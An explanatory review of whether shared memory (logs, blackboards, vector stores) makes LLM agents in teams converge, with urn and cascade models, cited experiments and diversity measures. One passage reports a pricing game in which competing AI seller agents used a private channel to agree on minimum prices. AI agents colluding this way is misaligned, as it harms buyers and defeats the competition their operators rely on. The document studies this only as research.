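# Does shared memory make LLM agents behave alike? Causes, evidence and measures of lost diversity

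## What agents share and what it means for them to become alike

A large language model (LLM) is a program that receives text and produces text in reply. An LLM agent uses such a model to work through a task step by step until it is finished, and can run code, search the web or edit files. Developers now run agents in teams, and many teams keep a common record, such as a message board, a document store or a log of past attempts, that every member can read and add to. The record saves agents from rediscovering what others have already found, but agents that read the same material may begin to act the same way. This matters when a team is useful because its members differ, as when reviewers check one another's work or researchers are meant to try different ideas. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which every member holds the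 same position and polling the group yields no more than polling one agent.

### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a program the model can call by writing a request in a set format. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

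That text is the prompt, also called the context. The model's only other source of information is what training left in its weights. The guide lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history as parts of the context. What the user types can be a small part of it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the context also includes files of project notes, short guides for particular jobs, and memories that the agent now saves automatically, according to the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

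Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one step of the loop as

$$a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i,\ m_t^i,\ \mathcal{Q})$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $o_t^i$ is what agent $i$ observes, including whatever part of the earlier conversation it can see. $m_t^i$ is what the agent has retrieved from memory, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task, and $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy, which in practice means the model together with its instructions. Agents on one team usually have the same $\mathcal{Q}$, and if they run on the same model they have nearly the same $\pi$. The remaining differences between them come mostly from $o$, from the randomness with which a model picks its words, and from $m$, which a shared memory affects.

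### Write, store, retrieve, read

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and according to Anthropic's guide, it recalls that text less accurately as the amount grows. Developers therefore keep much of what an agent has learned in external storage and retrieve parts of it when they seem useful.

The agent, or a routine in its scaffolding, first *writes* an entry, such as a result, a lesson or a summary of a conversation. Good systems write selectively. The entry then sits in the *store*, where the system may merge it with similar entries, correct it or delete it. Later, *retrieval* selects entries for a particular prompt. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common method. The system converts every entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It converts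 the agent's current query in the same way, finds the *k* nearest entries and appends them to the prompt. Simpler systems keep plain text files, usually a running summary and a dated log, and copy selected parts into the prompt. Finally, the model *reads* the prompt.

Only that last step can change what an agent does, so an entry that no agent retrieves has no effect. Sharing a store is a matter of degree, because two agents with access to the same store may read quite different entries if their queries differ.

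### One team, several kinds of memory

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are assigned to improve a program that forecasts a city's electricity demand. A has tried decision trees and reached an average error of 6%, while B has tried a neural network and reached 7%. C is about to start, and what it reads first depends on how the developers have arranged the team's memory.

| Arrangement | What the store holds | What C reads before its first attempt |
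|---|---|---|
| Full message history | Every message, in order | All that A and B wrote, dead ends included |
| Blackboard | A common workspace of plans, partial results and objections | The whole board as it stands |
| Vector store | Entries indexed by embedding | The few entries closest in meaning to C's query |
| Experiment log | One line per attempt: method, settings, score | "Trees, 6%; neural network, 7%" |
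| Broadcast summary | A digest, rewritten each round and sent to all | "Trees look best so far" |
| Private memory | A separate store for each agent | Nothing yet |
| Hybrid memory | Private histories and a shared stock of lessons | "Treat public holidays separately", without the history behind it |

In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) adapted the blackboard, an idea from the 1980s, for language models. Their system has a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner that deletes redundant messages, a decider that announces the answer, and experts created for each question. A control unit chooses which agents act next. Each chosen agent receives the entire board as its prompt and writes its reply on the board. Han and Zhang removed the agents' individual memories because the board already held everything, but agents can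 still settle disputes in a private space.

Agents that share a pool of information may still read different parts of it. In MetaGPT, one of the systems that Huang and colleagues survey, agents publish their work to a single pool, and each agent filters the pool by its role before anything enters its prompt. At the other extreme, every agent receives the same broadcast. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which an orchestrator, a coordinating agent, gathers every worker's output at the end of a round and sends one updated state back to all of them. In the paper's simulation of scientific peer review, a "meta-reviewer" summarises the discussion, so all the reviewers receive the same account, including the summariser's choices of emphasis.

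Huang and colleagues give TradingGPT as an example of private memory. Each trading agent keeps a separate memory so that its appetite for risk stays consistent, and the agents exchange selected views instead of whole histories. However, agents with separate stores build up duplicates of the same memories. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, define private, shared and hybrid memory for the same team. In their hybrid, each agent keeps its own record of past tasks, while the procedures distilled from those records go into a common store. They expect private stores to protect specialisation but scatter knowledge as the team grows, and a shared store to spread knowledge but return more irrelevant material as more agents write to it. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, judge that most real systems fall between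 fully private and fully shared memory.

### What homogenisation means

Homogenisation is an increase in the similarity of agents' behaviour, either over time or relative to a stated comparison. Ganesh and colleagues describe it as "agents converging to similar behaviors" and say that each use of the idea needs a precise working definition. To test for homogenisation, researchers must specify which behaviour and which agents they are measuring, and what they are comparing them with.

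The first kind of similarity is in behaviour, where agents can be alike in one respect and different in another. A, B and C might all use decision trees but write very different code, or describe the same plan in varied wording. Ganesh and colleagues track the numerical scores agents give, such as a 1 to 5 rating of whether a piece of code is ready to use. Two reviewers can both give a 4 for unrelated reasons, and a measure based on scores will count them as identical. Ganesh and colleagues treat three changes in these scores as aspects of homogenisation, namely conformity (the spread of scores shrinks), polarisation (the average moves towards an end of the scale) and inertia (the average moves less from round to round). But only conformity concerns how far the agents differ from one another, and a team's average can drift to an extreme while its members stay as far apart as before.

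How much discussion appears to make agents alike depends on what the groups are compared with. Fadel and colleagues had groups of 25 agents, each with an assigned persona and opinion, discuss contested topics for ten rounds. For each group, they also ran the same agents alone for ten rounds, showing each agent only its own earlier replies. In these solo runs, the variance in the agents' opinions fell by 44% on average. Comparing only a group's first and last rounds would wrongly attribute this loss to discussion. The groups still ended with less variance than their solo runs in 98 of 108 cases, so discussion did have an effect, but a smaller one than the groups' total fall in variance suggests.

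Researchers may compare the members of one team or the products of separate teams, and the two comparisons can give opposite results.

### Likeness with other causes

Three agents that multiply 17 by 24 should all get 408, and no useful diversity is lost when they do. Most teams are meant to agree on correct answers, but it is hard to tell from agreement alone whether an answer is correct. In Han and Zhang's system, all the agents reached consensus on 89.8% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the system answered 85.35% of them correctly. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents reached consensus only 29.4% of the time, yet the system got 72.8% right. Fadel and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing questions that have no correct answer, so convergence could not be a sign that the agents had found one.

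Agents may also act alike deliberately, because they benefit from matching, as drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, with a reward if the two letters matched and a penalty if they did not. Populations of 24 agents settled on one letter. This kind of uniformity is a success for the agents, but it may be bad for others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which competing sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A measure of diversity would register the identical prices, but it would be a mistake to call them an accidental by-product of shared reading.

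Agents also have a common prior, meaning the tendencies they share before any contact because they run on the same or similar models and prompts. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a computer game, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The story titles are better evidence of a common prior because they matched across separate runs, which points to the model and the prompt, whereas agents in the same run could conceivably have copied each other.

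### Within a team and between runs

Within-team diversity is how much the agents in one team differ from each other. Between-run diversity is how much separate runs of the same team setup differ. Suppose the forecasting team starts from scratch three times. With private memories, every run might produce one attempt with trees, one with a neural network and one with linear regression. The agents within each run differ, but the three runs look the same. With a shared log, each run might instead follow whatever scored well first, so that all the agents use trees in run 1, neural networks in run 2 and linear regression in run 3. Within-team diversity has then fallen to zero, while between-run diversity has risen. Pooling the nine attempts would hide both changes, because each method appears three times with or without the log.

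Something very similar happens in experiments by Ashery and colleagues. Their agents begin with several letters about equally popular and end each run with one, which varies from run to run. But the result depends on the agents' common prior. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly preferred A from the outset and populations systematically settled on it, so the agents ended up alike across runs as well as within them.

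*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found the same split with a very small shared record. Agents in separate groups, called "worlds", chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. In some versions, each agent could see how many times earlier agents in its world had recommended each song. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, recommendations became more concentrated on a few songs in all 13 models tested. Visible counts also led to different hits in different worlds, even with the same model and songs, whereas without counts each song's share of recommendations was almost the same across worlds.

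A published figure for "diversity" may measure differences between separate runs or differences among the members of one team. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes an analysis of 50 research proposals per topic, each from an independent team. *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation* (2024) compares ten simulations of a dialogue from identical starting conditions. These comparisons are both between runs, so neither shows whether the members of one team had grown alike.

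### The causal question

Would the same agents, doing the same task, differ more if each had its own memory?

"The same agents" means that the model, instructions and roles are fixed, and so is the common prior that comes with them. "The same task" means that it is also fixed whether a correct answer exists and whether agents benefit from matching each other. "Differ" refers to within-team diversity in a named behaviour after a stated amount of work. The only thing that changes is who can read and write the store. The effect of sharing is the diversity of the team with private memories minus that of the team with a shared memory, so a positive number means that sharing made the agents more alike.

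Fadel and colleagues come close to this design. They generated the first round once and reused it for both the group and its solo run, so any gap between the two must have arisen afterwards. But a solo run removes all contact, which is a larger change than giving each agent its own store. In the private arrangement of Wu and colleagues, agents cannot read one another's memories but can still talk during a task. The letter-matching agents of Ashery and colleagues had no shared store. Each kept a private record of its last five encounters, including its partners' choices, and this was enough for whole populations to converge. A team can therefore converge while its shared memory contributes little or nothing, because its messages would have produced convergence anyway.

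Shared memory may also make agents less alike. If A, B and C run on the same model and it tends to choose decision trees, then with private memories they could make three nearly identical attempts with trees. With a shared log, C would see that A and B had already tried trees and might try something else.

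## How a common memory can push agents toward one strategy

The argument that a shared memory makes agents alike describes a loop, and it needs four premises:

1. Agents read the store.
2. What they read changes what they do.
3. What they do goes back into the store, so a common strategy gains copies or a higher rank.
4. Several agents read the same items.

If all these premises hold, an arbitrary choice early in a project can determine what every agent does later. In the forecasting team, A might try decision trees for no particular reason, and the others might follow because they find trees in the log. But any of these premises can fail, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

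### Agents read the store

In many systems, the scaffolding retrieves entries from the shared memory and pastes them into the prompt, so the agent can't choose whether to read them. The claim that agents read the memory needs evidence only where reading is a tool call they can skip.

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), each run had four agents and a shared key-value store, which is a list of named values. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation, and neither could get the right answer without the other's half. No prompt mentioned other agents, and the instructions described the store as a place to keep intermediate work. Two researchers built the experiment independently and tested nine models. In 501 runs, an agent listed the store's contents and saw an entry that another agent had written, and in 493 of those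 runs an agent went on to read such an entry.

The agents were less reliable about looking at the right time. In a follow-up, every agent that needed a partner's half listed the store at its first step, when it was still empty. The standard prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". With that instruction, 99 of 100 GPT-6 Astra agents in one version and 97 of 100 in the other looked again after their partner had written something. Without it, none did in either version, although in most of those cases the partner had never written anything. When the researchers put the needed values into the store beforehand, all four models they tested found them and answered correctly in at least 96% of valid runs. So agents that start together can miss each other's records, but an agent that joins after the records are written will probably read them.

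An agent can read an entry without using it. In one run, an agent with an unrelated task opened an entry containing 77, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted its own answer, 52.

### What they read changes what they do

The early evidence comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and studied three agents: one that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. For each new task, the agent received from memory one to four past cases with similar inputs, and their stored outputs. The researchers measured how close the new input was to the retrieved inputs and how close the new output was to the stored outputs. The two similarities rose together as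 the memory grew, a pattern they call experience-following.

That correlation alone does not show copying, because two cars approaching similar junctions ought to take similar paths whether or not one has a record of the other. In a more convincing test, the researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved cases the same but replaced the stored outputs with correct trajectories, and the agent did better from the start. Since nothing else had changed, the stored outputs must have been influencing its driving.

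Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, tested newer models and measured variety directly. They assembled 1,000 histories from real conversations between people and chatbots, each containing a clear preference. They paired each history with an open question on a related subject that the preference did not need to decide. A preference for Python in one kind of program, for instance, could lead to a question about which language to use for a quite different one. Six models answered each question ten times. They did so with memories retrieved by one of five systems, with the whole history in the prompt, or with neither. Another model sorted the ten replies into groups that would be equally useful to the person asking, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups:

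$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the fraction of replies in group $j$. The entropy is 0 when all ten replies fall into one group and about 3.3 when each falls into its own. A split of five, three and two gives 1.49, close to GPT-6 Sol's average of 1.46 without memory. With mem0, the memory system that narrowed replies most, GPT-6 Sol's average fell to 0.67. Across all models and memory systems, entropy was 34.1% lower than with no memory and 34.7% lower than with the full history. All ten replies fell into a single group for about 34% of questions with a memory system, against 6% without memory. The full history contained the same preference but hardly changed the average entropy, so the narrowing seems to come from selecting a few items and showing them to the model.

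Ten replies based on the same retrieved notes are much like ten agents reading the same items from one store. But Tan and colleagues compared memory with no memory, not shared memory with private memories. Each history also imitates a single user and never changes, so replies are not added to the store. They kept only questions that had drawn varied answers in a trial, which left plenty of room for memory to reduce that variety.

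Agents do not follow everything they retrieve. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared raw experience (step-by-step records of past attempts) with condensed experience (short lessons drawn from those records). The researchers emptied, scrambled or replaced each kind and checked whether performance changed. Performance fell sharply on most tasks when they damaged the raw records, but usually changed little when they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with strings of symbols. The pattern was the same in a multi-agent framework. This would weaken the loop in teams that share summaries instead of full records. However, Zhao and colleagues measured success, and a lesson could change which method an agent tries without changing how often it succeeds. Many of the lessons were also vague, whereas a remembered preference for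 Python identifies a specific option, and in MemBubble such preferences did change the models' choices.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that removing retrieval memory from a simulated group of agents made their wording more varied but their meanings less varied, both within runs and between them. There were only three runs of each version, so this is thin evidence against the view that less memory means more diversity. One possible explanation is that memory gave the agents material they would not have come up with alone.

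### What they do goes back into the store

A memory can reinforce a strategy only if agents add to it, and some models rarely do. In the original version of the key-value experiment, the agents that held half of a calculation wrote to the store in every valid run with GPT-6 Astra, in 9 of 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. This limit does not apply to teams whose scaffolding logs every attempt automatically.

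Xiong and colleagues tested how storing a health-records agent's outputs in its memory affected its accuracy. With a fixed memory of 100 correct cases, the agent got 16.9% of tasks right. When it stored every new output, good or bad, the memory grew to 2,411 records and accuracy fell to 13.0%. When it stored only outputs that matched the known answers, accuracy rose to 38.9%. Mistakes in the memory led to similar mistakes, which the agent then stored as further examples. This was one agent with its own memory, but in a shared store the whole team could use the same records.

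Popularity can also determine which records survive. One deletion rule tested by Xiong and colleagues removes any record that the agent has retrieved no more than a set number of times in a recent period. Combined with the strict entry rule, it cut the health-records memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy, so developers have good reason to use it. In a team, though, it would tend to discard unusual approaches that no agent has retrieved recently. The visible counts in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues similarly reinforce what is already popular.

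Design choices can break this link. If a store merges duplicates, ten identical attempts carry no more weight than one, and if it admits records by quality, a strategy gains nothing from popularity alone. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) compare the rules for entry to selective breeding. They warn that too much sharing produces homogenisation and correlated mistakes, while too little leaves agents repeating each other's errors. Their evidence is a set of records from one running system, with no controlled comparison. Selecting for quality also does not guarantee variety, because a quality filter may fill the store with trees if trees have the best score so far.

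### Several agents read the same items

Agents that share a store can still retrieve different entries, so how strongly the memory pushes them toward one strategy depends on the overlap ratio, the fraction of retrieved material that is the same for all agents. With a broadcast summary, the ratio is 1. With a vector store, it depends on the queries. Agents that run on the same model and work on the same task will probably phrase their queries alike and retrieve the same few records. Filtering by role, as in MetaGPT, lowers the overlap.

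*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) gives a simple model of how overlap reduces the number of separate clues a group has. Eight searchers look for a prize hidden in one of sixteen boxes, and each has a clue that points to the right box 20% of the time. With probability $c$, a searcher repeats a clue from a common source instead of getting its own. If $K$ searchers repeat it, and $K$ is at least one, the group has only $8 - K + 1$ separate clues. That averages about five when $c$ is 0.5, and it is one when everybody copies. Copying also makes agreement a poor guide to the truth. When $c$ is 0.4 and six searchers name one box while two name another, the box with two votes is more likely to be right, because the six votes may well be a single clue repeated.

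### The loop as an urn

A model from probability theory describes the loop when all four premises hold and agents copy strategies without judging them. Suppose the forecasting team's store starts with one record of using trees and one of using a neural network. Each agent in turn picks a record at random, uses its strategy and adds a new record of that strategy to the store.

The first agent picks trees with probability 1/2. If it does, the store then holds two records of trees and one of a network, so the second agent picks trees with probability 2/3. The same reasoning applies if the first agent picks the network, so the two agents agree with probability 2/3. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The probability of a sequence of choices doesn't depend on their order, so any two agents agree with probability 2/3, however late they choose. With separate stores, each starting with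 one record of each kind, two agents agree with probability 1/2.

Over many runs, trees and networks remain equally common. The mix inside each store is what becomes lopsided. In the long run the share of trees, $x$, settles at a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so in a fifth of stores one strategy ends up with more than 90% of the records. Averaging the chance of agreement over those values gives the same result as before:

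$$\int_0^1 \left[x^2 + (1-x)^2\right]dx = \frac{2}{3}$$

Plain copying is the mild case. Suppose the store has reached six records of trees and four of networks. A random pick gives trees 60% of the time. If retrieval favours common items, for example by weighting each strategy by the square of its count, the probability becomes

$$\frac{6^2}{6^2+4^2} = \frac{36}{52} \approx 0.69$$

and one more record of trees raises it to 49/65, or 0.75. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* sets out what happens when the weight is the count raised to a power $p$. Below $p = 1$ the shares even out, and at $p = 1$ the process is the Pólya urn. Above it, one strategy eventually receives every new record. With squared counts and one record of each kind at the start, the chance that every later agent does whatever the first one did is $\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{16}{17}\times\cdots$,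 or about 54%.

A shared store can push agents toward one strategy even if it does not rank records by popularity. If six of ten records use trees, an agent that reads three records at random and follows the majority will choose trees with probability 2/3, which is more than their 60% share.

Real agents sometimes ignore the store. Suppose they do so a fifth of the time and toss a coin instead. Under plain copying, the mix then eventually returns to half and half, though very slowly. Under squared weights, the leading strategy still settles at about 89% of the records, and agents would have to ignore the store at least half the time to prevent a lasting lead. So whether one strategy comes to dominate a team depends a good deal on how sharply its agents respond to popularity.

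Researchers can measure that response. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a small open model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too, repeating each question 200 times. The probability of sharing was close to zero when few accounts had shared and close to one when all had. For an agent following 20 accounts, the probability passed one half when roughly 30% had shared. The number of accounts that had shared mattered as well as the proportion. The agent shared at most 1% of the time when 2 accounts out of 10 had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had. These figures will not carry over to a research team, because the prompt told the agent to maximise engagement and sharing a post is quite unlike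 choosing a forecasting method, but the same procedure could be used on such a team.

Under squared weights, one strategy also comes to dominate each agent's private store, and the agent stops varying what it does. But chance decides which strategy wins independently in each store. If two strategies are equally likely to win, five agents with private stores all settle on the same one with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 1/16, while five agents with one shared store are certain to. A team can therefore stay diverse even when every member is locked into one strategy. Private stores preserve less diversity if the agents have a strong common prior. If each agent with a private store would settle on trees 90% of the time, two such agents agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so sharing a store would remove little diversity.

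### When agents reason about each other's choices

The agents in the urn copy blindly, but agents that reason carefully can also converge on one choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory. In it, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private signal that is more likely to be right than wrong, and each sees what earlier people chose but not their signals.

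The first person follows her signal. The second person makes the same choice if his signal agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it conflicts, because the two signals then cancel out. If both adopt, the third person infers that the first signal was favourable and that the second probably was too. Together these outweigh one unfavourable signal of her own, so she adopts regardless of her signal. Her choice therefore gives the next person no new information, and everyone after her is in the same position. This is an information cascade, and it starts as soon as one option leads by two.

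If each person's signal is right 70% of the time, the first two people start a correct cascade with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195. Otherwise the process starts again with the next two people. About one group in four therefore ends up in the wrong cascade, and adding more people doesn't lower that share.

If people could see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, evidence would keep accumulating and they would eventually settle on the right option. People who see only the choices also end up alike, but they may all be wrong. In a shared log, an entry that gives only the chosen method shows agents a choice, while one that includes the test results behind it also shows them the signal.

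Cascades are also fragile. Nobody after the second person adds any evidence, so a small amount of new public information can reverse the trend, whereas in the squared-weight urn every copy makes a reversal less likely. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020) explains that if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, there is always some chance that the next person's signal will be strong enough to make them choose differently from the crowd. An agent that has just run a decisive experiment could have such a signal.

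It is less clear that language models reason this way. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, prove that a sequence of LLM agents forms a cascade. However, in the agents they construct, the language model only interprets the text, and a separate component applies Bayes' rule and decides. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models making their own decisions. Each received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, all with a stated accuracy. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, with 1 as the correct weight under Bayes' rule. In a medical task and an investment task, where the evidence was right 67% and 70% of the time, the models gave both sources too little weight. In a legal task where it was right 55% of the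 time, they gave the advisers' decisions a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. The models therefore relied most on others when the evidence was least accurate, which is a concern for teams working on hard problems. But the researchers changed the subject along with the accuracy, so the legal setting might explain the result.

### The same evidence, the same best option

Agents can also converge without imitating each other. If a shared memory gives them the same evidence and each picks the best option based on it, they will all pick the same one. This happens even if they write nothing back to the memory, and hiding popularity counts would not prevent it.

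Suppose exactly one of three methods works, and the chances are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each of five searchers does best individually by choosing the first method, but if they all do, the group succeeds only 40% of the time. If they spread out over all three methods, the group always succeeds. If each searcher chooses independently at random using those same probabilities, at least one picks the working method 87% of the time.

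Nakajima works out the same problem exactly for the eight searchers and sixteen boxes, this time with independent clues.

| How the searchers choose | Chance that someone finds the prize |
|---|---|
| All open the box that the pooled clues favour | 38.3% |
| They open eight different boxes and ignore the clues | 50.0% |
| They see the pooled clues, choose separately and split the prize if several find it | 59.9% |
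| Each follows its own clue | 83.2% |
| A planner sends them to the eight likeliest boxes | 85.9% |

Searchers who follow their own clues fail only if all eight clues are wrong, so the group's chance of success is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83.2%. Pooling the clues raises the accuracy of the best single guess from 20% to 38.3%, but if all eight searchers act on that guess, they make the same attempt. The planner uses the same pooled clues and does best of all, so the loss comes from how the group acts on the information. Even if only one of the eight abandons its own clue for the group's favourite, the chance of success falls by 4.1 percentage points.

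The paradox applies to searches in which one success is enough. A team that has to submit a single answer does better by pooling. Nakajima shows that the problem shrinks when there is plenty of evidence, and mentions AI agents with a common memory as one application but does not test any.

### Reading the store to avoid what others have tried

In the urn model, a record of trees always makes the next agent more likely to use trees. If agents read the shared memory to avoid repeating work, the same record makes the next agent less likely to use them. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives avoiding redundant effort as one reason to keep a shared memory.

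Suppose each agent uses the strategy with fewer records in the store, and tosses a coin when the counts are equal. The first agent chooses at random and the second chooses the other strategy. Over time the store stays close to evenly split, as *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) notes for negative feedback in general.

If diversity is the chance that two agents differ, it is 1/2 with private stores and 1/3 with a shared store and plain copying. The effect of sharing (private minus shared) is therefore +1/6. Under the avoidance rule, the first two agents always differ, so the effect for them is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. The store and its starting contents are the same under both rules, and an agent's instructions may decide which rule it follows.

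## Measuring diversity in what agents write

In the urn model, every record names one of two strategies, so it is easy to count how many agents agree. Real agents write plans, arguments and explanations that are almost never identical, so researchers need to measure how similar two texts are and combine many such measurements into one score for a team. The result can depend on both the similarity measure and the method of combining the measurements.

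### Wording and meaning

Lexical diversity is variety in wording. A common measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number. Suppose A writes "trees handle holidays well" and B writes "trees handle weekends well". Together they use six two-word sequences, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 5/6, or 0.83. Another measure, Self-BLEU, scores how much each text's word sequences overlap with those of the others. A high score means repetition, so researchers usually report one minus Self-BLEU.

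Semantic diversity is variety in meaning. "Use decision trees for public holidays" and "a tree-based model would suit days off" share hardly any words but make the same proposal.

Lexical and semantic diversity can change separately. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran several methods of producing scientific ideas 15 times per prompt. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revised its own ideas instead of answering once, lexical diversity across runs rose from 69.0 to 75.7 out of 100. Semantic diversity rose only from 2.54 to 2.59, a change no larger than its standard deviation. In the semantic collapse study, the two moved in opposite directions when the researchers removed memory.

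*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares word-sequence measures, embedding measures and ratings by a language model judge. The three gave similar rankings of methods by the novelty of their responses, with rank correlations of at least 0.72 across 60 conditions, but they agreed less on individual outputs. Word-sequence diversity scores were already close to their maximum for sets of ten responses that the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5, so they can't separate moderately varied sets from very varied ones.

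### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Researchers can compare meanings with the same kind of embeddings that memory systems use for retrieval. Each embedding model produces lists of a fixed length, such as 384 numbers for the small model MiniLM or 768 for nomic-embed-text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ match:

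$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator adds up the products of numbers in the same position, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1, those at right angles 0, and opposite ones −1.

The simplest score for a group of $n$ texts is the mean pairwise cosine distance:

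$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left[1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\right]$$

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* also uses an order parameter, an idea from physics, which compares each text with the group's average embedding $\bar v$:

$$\phi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v_i,\bar v)$$

The paper reports $1-\phi$ as "structural disorder" and treats it as a separate dimension of diversity from pairwise distance. But if every embedding has length 1, the two carry the same information. Each cosine is then $v_i\cdot\bar v/\|\bar v\|$, and the average of these is $\bar v\cdot\bar v/\|\bar v\|$, which is just $\|\bar v\|$. The squared length of $\bar v$ is an average over $n^2$ products. Of these, $n$ multiply an embedding by itself and equal 1, and the other $n(n-1)$ have a mean of $\bar s = 1-D$. So

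$$\phi=\|\bar v\|=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\bar s}{n}}$$

For a fixed number of texts, either score determines the other. With 50 proposals per topic, applying this formula to the paper's pairwise distances for five team structures gives values of $1-\phi$ within 0.004 of the published ones.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that works like a count. Put all the similarities into a table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, where $K_{ij}=\cos(v_i,v_j)$, and divide every entry by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this scaled table show how the texts are distributed over independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so each is the share that belongs to one direction. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy:

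$$VS=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi Score measures the effective number of distinct texts in a set. It is 1 when all $n$ texts are identical and $n$ when the vectors representing them are all at right angles to each other. A set of $m$ equally common types with nothing in common scores $m$, however many copies of each type it contains. If a large team's texts fall into two, four or eight such types, the Vendi Score is 2, 4 or 8, while the mean pairwise distance is about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875. Once there are several types, adding more barely changes the mean distance.

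### Two effective numbers for one committee

Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, tested whether agents with different roles reason differently. Three agents ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, prompted as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Each wrote 128 tokens of reasoning (roughly a hundred words) on each of 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. Patel embedded the reasoning and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.888 and a mean effective rank of 2.17 out of a maximum of 3. A second run on the same problems gave nearly the same figures. Patel concludes that such a committee has the diversity of "roughly two independent chains, not three".

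The Vendi Score gives a lower count. If each pair of agents has a similarity of 0.888, $K$ has one eigenvalue of $1+2\times0.888=2.776$ and two of $1-0.888=0.112$. Dividing by 3 gives shares of 0.925, 0.037 and 0.037. Their entropy is 0.317, and the Vendi Score is $e^{0.317}$, or 1.37.

Patel's effective rank comes from a different matrix, $E$, which has the three embeddings as its rows. It uses the singular values $\sigma_j$ of $E$, which measure how far the rows extend in each independent direction:

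$$\text{effective rank}(E)=\exp\left(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\right),\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_\ell\sigma_\ell}$$

For embeddings of length 1, the singular values of $E$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $K$. Here they are 1.666, 0.335 and 0.335, which gives shares of 0.713, 0.143 and 0.143 and an effective rank of 2.22. Patel's average of 2.17 is slightly lower, probably because the similarities vary. For example, similarities of 0.95, 0.857 and 0.857 also average 0.888 but give an effective rank of 2.16. Patel's formula also leaves the embeddings at their original lengths, which could shift the result a little.

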